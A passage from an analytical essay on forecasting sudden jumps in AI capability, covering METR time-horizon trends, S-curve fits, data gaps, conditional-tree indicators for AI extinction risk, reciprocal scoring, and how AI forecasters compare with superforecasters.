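The horizon also seems to have started growing faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues cite a possible drop in its doubling time from seven months to four. Epoch AI estimates that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, which would mean a doubling time of five months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold with a doubling time of seven months, 28-fold with five months and 64-fold with four.

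The horizon and the index rise closely together, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely heavily on maths, programming and similar tasks. If AI companies concentrated on these subjects, both could accelerate even if AI's other abilities did not.

### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's time-horizon data fit a coming slowdown as well as they fit continued exponential growth. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. If its ceiling is K, its growth rate at horizon h is r(1 − h/K), where r is the initial rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%, which is hard to notice in noisy data. At half the ceiling, it has fallen by 50%.

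They fitted a simple S-curve to 15 leading models and found that it had passed its halfway point on 6 June 2025. Later results contradict this curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its halfway value, and Bengio and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon in 2025 at about 2.5 hours, so the ceiling could be only about five hours. The record reached about five hours by January 2026. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. In 2025, 50% horizons were about five times as long as 80% horizons, and that ratio would give Mythos a 50% horizon of about 15 hours. METR revised its test during this period, so the comparison is rough, but 15 hours is far above the curve's ceiling.

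The simple curve had matched the earlier data well partly because it was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to recent models. An error of five minutes is small for a model with a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it is many times GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds. METR's exponential curve was fitted to minimise proportional errors instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two curves is not fair.

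Their main model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of a model's basic ability and the boost it gets from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep the total rising. In their model, basic ability reaches the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, and reasoning does so in June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so results from before then can't show which forecast is more accurate.

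Epoch AI's index gives indirect evidence that progress had not slowed by June 2026. The record score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. None of the models listed from July beat the June record, but such a short pause is weak evidence of a slowdown, since o1's record lasted more than three months.

The mathematical results of September to November 2026 make an early plateau less likely, though not as much as it might seem, because a run of famous solutions can continue for a while after AI systems stop improving. In the many-attempts model, if progress stopped in year 3, each unsolved problem of that difficulty would still have a 63% chance of being solved every year. Ge and colleagues themselves say that another advance as large as reasoning could keep growth exponential, so the disagreement is largely about how often such advances will come.

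### Weaknesses in the data

All these trends depend on limited public data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the data available on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven systems had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR 50% horizon, so any forecast of the horizon from computing power has to rely on those seven.

The gaps are systematic. Estimates of computing power were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and METR's figures covered none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights. Costa chose the systems and did not attempt a complete count, so the shares could differ in a larger sample. But forecasters care most about the most advanced closed systems, and the relationship between computing power and ability may be different for those systems.

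The measurements also come from very few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 results in the audit that weren't announcements of new models. If its tasks reward skills that companies have recently been training, all 52 results could overstate progress in the same way, and collecting more METR results wouldn't reveal the error.

A change in the test can look like faster progress in AI. Seven systems have results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test, and a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjusting them could see a seven-month doubling time shrink to 5.8 months, an apparent acceleration of 21%. That is about half the 40% acceleration Epoch AI found in its April 2026 analysis, which avoided this problem by using version 1.1 throughout.

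Even the size of that correction is uncertain. It is based on only seven systems, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0-fold to 2.6-fold. Costa estimates that about 31 systems would have to be tested on both scales to reliably detect a 10% difference between them.

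## Methods that could give warning of AI jumps

Better data would make trends easier to extend, but forecasters can also use the data they have differently. The easiest change is to raise every forecast of AI progress, since so many have been too low.

### Raising every forecast

Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. If this is a systematic bias, they could measure their average error and correct for it. But he reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

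One reason for doubt is that many of the misses may share a cause. Ho and colleagues calculate that someone who extended the capability trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated what followed. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model. A forecaster who didn't foresee reasoning models would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue because of that single error.

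The two explanations call for different corrections. Suppose forecasters expected five benchmark scores to rise by 10 points each last year, and each rose by 15. They now expect each to rise by another 15.

| | Habit of guessing low | One shared surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Why they were wrong | They always expect two thirds of the true rise | A new training method raised the pace from 10 points to 15 |
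| Best forecast for next year | 22.5 points | 15 points |
| Chance that all five scores rise by more than 20 points | High | The chance of another such surprise, perhaps 20% |

If the cause was a surprise common to all five benchmarks, forecasters should keep their middle estimate and assign a higher probability to a large rise on all five at once.

Repeated misses are stronger evidence of a habit of guessing too low when they have separate causes. Suppose a forecaster with the habit guesses too low 90% of the time, and one without it 50% of the time. Five independent misses favour the habit by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 to one. Five misses with a single cause favour it by only 1.8 to one, the same as a single miss.

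Neither the surprise of reasoning models nor a permanent habit of guessing low fully explains the forecasters' record. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still guessing low in late 2025, even though reasoning models had been public for a year. But respondents to the AI Digest survey came close on most benchmarks, and an older survey also counts against a permanent habit. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the predictions of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones with what had happened six years later, and finds them "just right" overall.

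A correction fitted to past errors can also move forecasts in the wrong direction, as one based on the 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions would have done. Today it is reasonable to raise forecasts modestly for hard mathematics and programming, where forecasters have kept guessing too low after seeing the faster trend, but the case for raising all AI forecasts is weak.

The correction gives as much lead time as the original forecast, but the warning is imprecise. Tripling the odds turns a 5% forecast into 14%. A government that prepares for any event above 10% would then have to prepare for every event that forecasters had put at 5%. If the original forecasts were right, 95 out of 100 of these alarms would be false. Like other corrections for past errors, this one also doesn't improve discrimination.

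### Choosing what to watch

Forecasters can look for indicators of an event with conditional questions, which involve estimating how likely one event is if another happens. For example, if AI solving a certain open problem next year would raise a forecaster's probability of a larger breakthrough from 10% to 30%, she should watch for progress on that problem.

The answer doesn't show that one event causes the other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths if a government imposes a mandate, even though she thinks masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. An indicator can give good warning without being a cause, but a government choosing a response needs to know what would change the outcome.

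The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find good indicators, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It worked as follows:

1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability of extinction, then for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot.
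2. A team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to cut the list.
4. The superforecasters and 11 experts then gave more careful forecasts on the remaining questions, at about 20 minutes each.

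The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move her forecast. Write U for the final outcome and c for the indicator. The value is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new forecast q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is the improvement in log score that she expects from learning the answer. Dividing it by the improvement she would expect from learning U itself gives the share of her uncertainty that the indicator removes.

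Suppose she gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and compares two indicators.

| | Chance that it happens | Her forecast if it happens | Her forecast if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Dramatic sign | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 6% |

The dramatic sign would almost settle the question, but she will probably never see it. The moderate sign is more than twice as useful, partly because its absence is also informative. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

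### What the AI risk study found

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows how much some of the questions would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.3% |
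| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.3% |
| A machine wins a long-running bet on the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.3% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The result was statistically significant, but only eight superforecasters took part, and one strong opinion could lift a question to the top. Every question also had at least one respondent who found it uninformative or nearly so. The filtering worked poorly for the experts, whose second-ranked question for 2030 was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list.

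Both groups ranked the question about money, votes and movement first among those for 2030. The superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25% and said a yes to that question would make it about 13 times as likely. The experts started at 16.8% and said a yes would roughly double the risk. The two forecasts would then be about 3% and 32%, still a tenfold gap.

The method measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. If all eight superforecasters misunderstand how AI progresses, they'll choose uninformative indicators and rate them highly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would.

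Indicators can appear anywhere from months to decades before the outcome they warn of, but the most convincing ones may appear late. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in AI's abilities and whether developers had aligned it. If a government waits until AI has caused mass deaths, it will have strong evidence but little time to act. Applying the method to jumps in capability is still a proposal, and the final outcome there could be only a year or two away.

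### Thresholds for action

An indicator helps only if somebody responds to it. People can agree beforehand on a measure, the level that triggers a response, and the response itself, which makes it harder to explain the evidence away once acting on it becomes burdensome. The forecasting question about money, votes and movement sets a precise threshold, which AI systems would meet, for example, by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But this threshold is for settling a forecast and doesn't commit anyone to a response.

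The trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If a measure doubles at a steady rate, the lead time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the trigger and the dangerous level. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous in some way when it can complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and that preparing takes eight months.

| Trigger | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling speeds up to every 3 months | One new model doubles the record at once |
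|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 months' warning | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5 hours | 15 months' warning | 9 months | 10 months |

The 10-hour trigger works only if the trend stays the same. The 5-hour trigger leaves enough time in all three cases, but if progress stays steady, precautions start five months earlier than under the 10-hour trigger. As with warnings of civil war, whether the earlier start is worthwhile depends on what the precautions cost and how much harm they would prevent. Neither trigger would help if capability jumped from below 5 hours to above 40 with a single new model.

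The numbers are invented, and the dangerous level is the hardest one to know. If AI becomes dangerous at 20 hours rather than 40, the 5-hour trigger gives 10 months' warning instead of 15. If AI is still safe at 40 hours, the alarm is false, and the lower trigger makes the false alarm last longer.

### Scoring forecasts that resolve too late

Waiting until 2100 to reward good forecasts about this century is impractical, so organisers can use reciprocal scoring instead. They split skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used a version of this method.

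The idea is that if a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth. But forecasters could agree on a lazy answer. If everyone says pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, everyone wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that such an agreement fails if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always do the research, at least when the prize is large enough and they believe careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

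They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about conditions at the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three groups. The first group competed for prizes under ordinary scoring, and the second competed under reciprocal scoring, which compared their answers with those of superforecasters. The third, a control group, received prizes at random. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered under ordinary scoring.

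| Group | Median error, best guess | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on people's best guesses, and both clearly beat the control group.

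The last column is weaker evidence about unlikely outcomes than it seems. Participants gave five values, ranging from one they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers then added up the squared distances between these values and the result. Someone can minimise that total by giving the same number five times, so the measure penalises honest wide ranges. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on questions about the next few weeks, but not that it produces good estimates of rare events.

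The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen an unpublished result and gives a breakthrough a 30% chance, but expects the other team to say 5%. She will also say 5% if she cares only about the prize, while her best answer is 17.5%, halfway between the two, if she cares equally about the prize and the truth.

Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure newspaper article but not for a company secret, which the whole team would miss 95% of the time if each person had a 0.1% chance of finding it.

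In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using the method more widely but accept that the gains may be limited to questions one to five years ahead. The method can in principle produce an estimate decades before an event. But two teams that share a blind spot both score well, so agreement between them isn't a reason to trust a low forecast.

### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

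AI systems can now answer forecasting questions almost as well as the best humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system on its benchmark, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

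"Indistinguishable" means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the Institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions AI systems have answered since then. It plans a new round with superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. It also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market can score well but can't warn of anything the market has missed. Both criticisms are sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer.

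Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running new contests. The table shows how a team of the best bots did against a team of professional forecasters (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
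| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A score of −20 is like giving the true answer a 41% probability when the professionals give it 50%, while −0.26 is like giving it 49.9%. The summer gap was far from statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

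These contests mostly cover events a few months away, and a good average score is little evidence that a forecaster's 1% forecasts are accurate. AI forecasters could help test such forecasts because they are cheap. According to Alexander, hiring superforecasters for one problem can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions about unlikely events, enough to check whether its 1% forecasts are accurate.

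Testing language models on past events would be quicker than waiting for new ones, but the questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) compares this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can grade the answer only if humans have already found it by 2035, so the question implies that the answer is yes. Claude failed to make a similar inference when it gave the Riemann proof a 0.05% chance.

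### AI forecasters on conditional questions and science

Conditional trees are laborious for people to fill in, because ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations. An AI system could fill in all of them. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

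The Institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which nobody can do with a real election. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real events, though.

The evidence on scientific advances is less encouraging. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a benchmark of questions about 4,760 results from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked which method had led to a result, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, where guessing would give 50%.

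The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months late on average, and the older GPT-4o's were three years late. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025.

Part of that lateness comes from the test, which covers only advances that had already appeared. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks an advance is equally likely to arrive in 2026 or 2030. Her average date is 2028, which will look two years late in a test that includes only advances that arrived in 2026.

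The yes-or-no result is hard to interpret as well. Many of the questions whose answer is "no" are slightly altered versions of real findings, so a model has to pick out the exact claim that scientists went on to publish. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on events it could have read about because they happened before its training data ended. The questions may therefore be too fine-grained to show whether a model can predict a large advance. Wu and colleagues found that letting models search older literature helped but didn't remove the errors.

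AI does better when it compares two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models, after training on past results, matched or beat leading models at predicting which of two ideas would work better. The test covered only research on language processing. Such a system could help identify a promising method, but a government still wouldn't know when the method will work.

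Predictions of the ideas themselves are harder to score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic and compared the ideas the models suggested with later papers. An older model, Qwen2.5, outscored GPT-4.1 and its successor in the Qwen series. Its forecasts were broader, and broad forecasts are easier to match. The researchers couldn't tell how much of its lead this explained.

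AI forecasters could give a new estimate every day at little expense, so how early they could warn of a jump depends mainly on what information they can find. Their record on AI jumps is no better than that of human forecasters, and both contributed to the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem.

### What AI companies know first

AI companies see their own results first, so outside forecasters lack some of the best evidence. A company also knows how many attempts its systems will make at a famous problem, which can matter as much as their success rate per attempt. Announcing the number of planned attempts could therefore be as useful to forecasters as publishing a test score.

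Disclosure gives more extra warning the longer a company would otherwise stay silent. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof four days after his timeline ended, so publishing at once would have given only four more days of warning. But one forecaster knew GPT-4's score on the MMLU exam questions many months before the public did. Regular reports on unreleased models would be more useful for slow releases like GPT-4's than for a proof that a company publishes within a week.

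Early reports also bring false alarms. Suppose a company runs 200 internal tests a year, and 1% of them show a large jump by luck. That produces two false reports a year, so if real jumps come once every two years, 80% of the reports are false. Repeating each surprising test before reporting it would cut the false reports from luck to one every 50 years, and 96% of the reports would then be real. Repetition wouldn't catch an error that recurs, such as a high score caused by test answers in the training data.

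Forecasts by AI companies' employees could reveal a danger before there is a result to report, but the few known forecasts vary in accuracy. Demis Hassabis was roughly right about when AI would solve a Millennium problem, while OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Insiders may have an advantage in judging what a system can do but not how the public will react, though two cases aren't enough to establish this.

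A better test would collect employees' probabilities on fixed questions, keep them sealed, and later compare them with outside forecasts made on the same day. The employees would need protection from pressure to make their company look good. Without such records, the result would be as hard to interpret as the comparison between superforecasters and intelligence analysts.

Public disclosure can also hasten the event it warns about, as a rumour about the Millennium problems did in September 2026. Companies could reduce this risk by reporting privately to a government or an outside evaluator, which would have time to prepare without alerting competitors. Forecasters without access to these reports would still be surprised.
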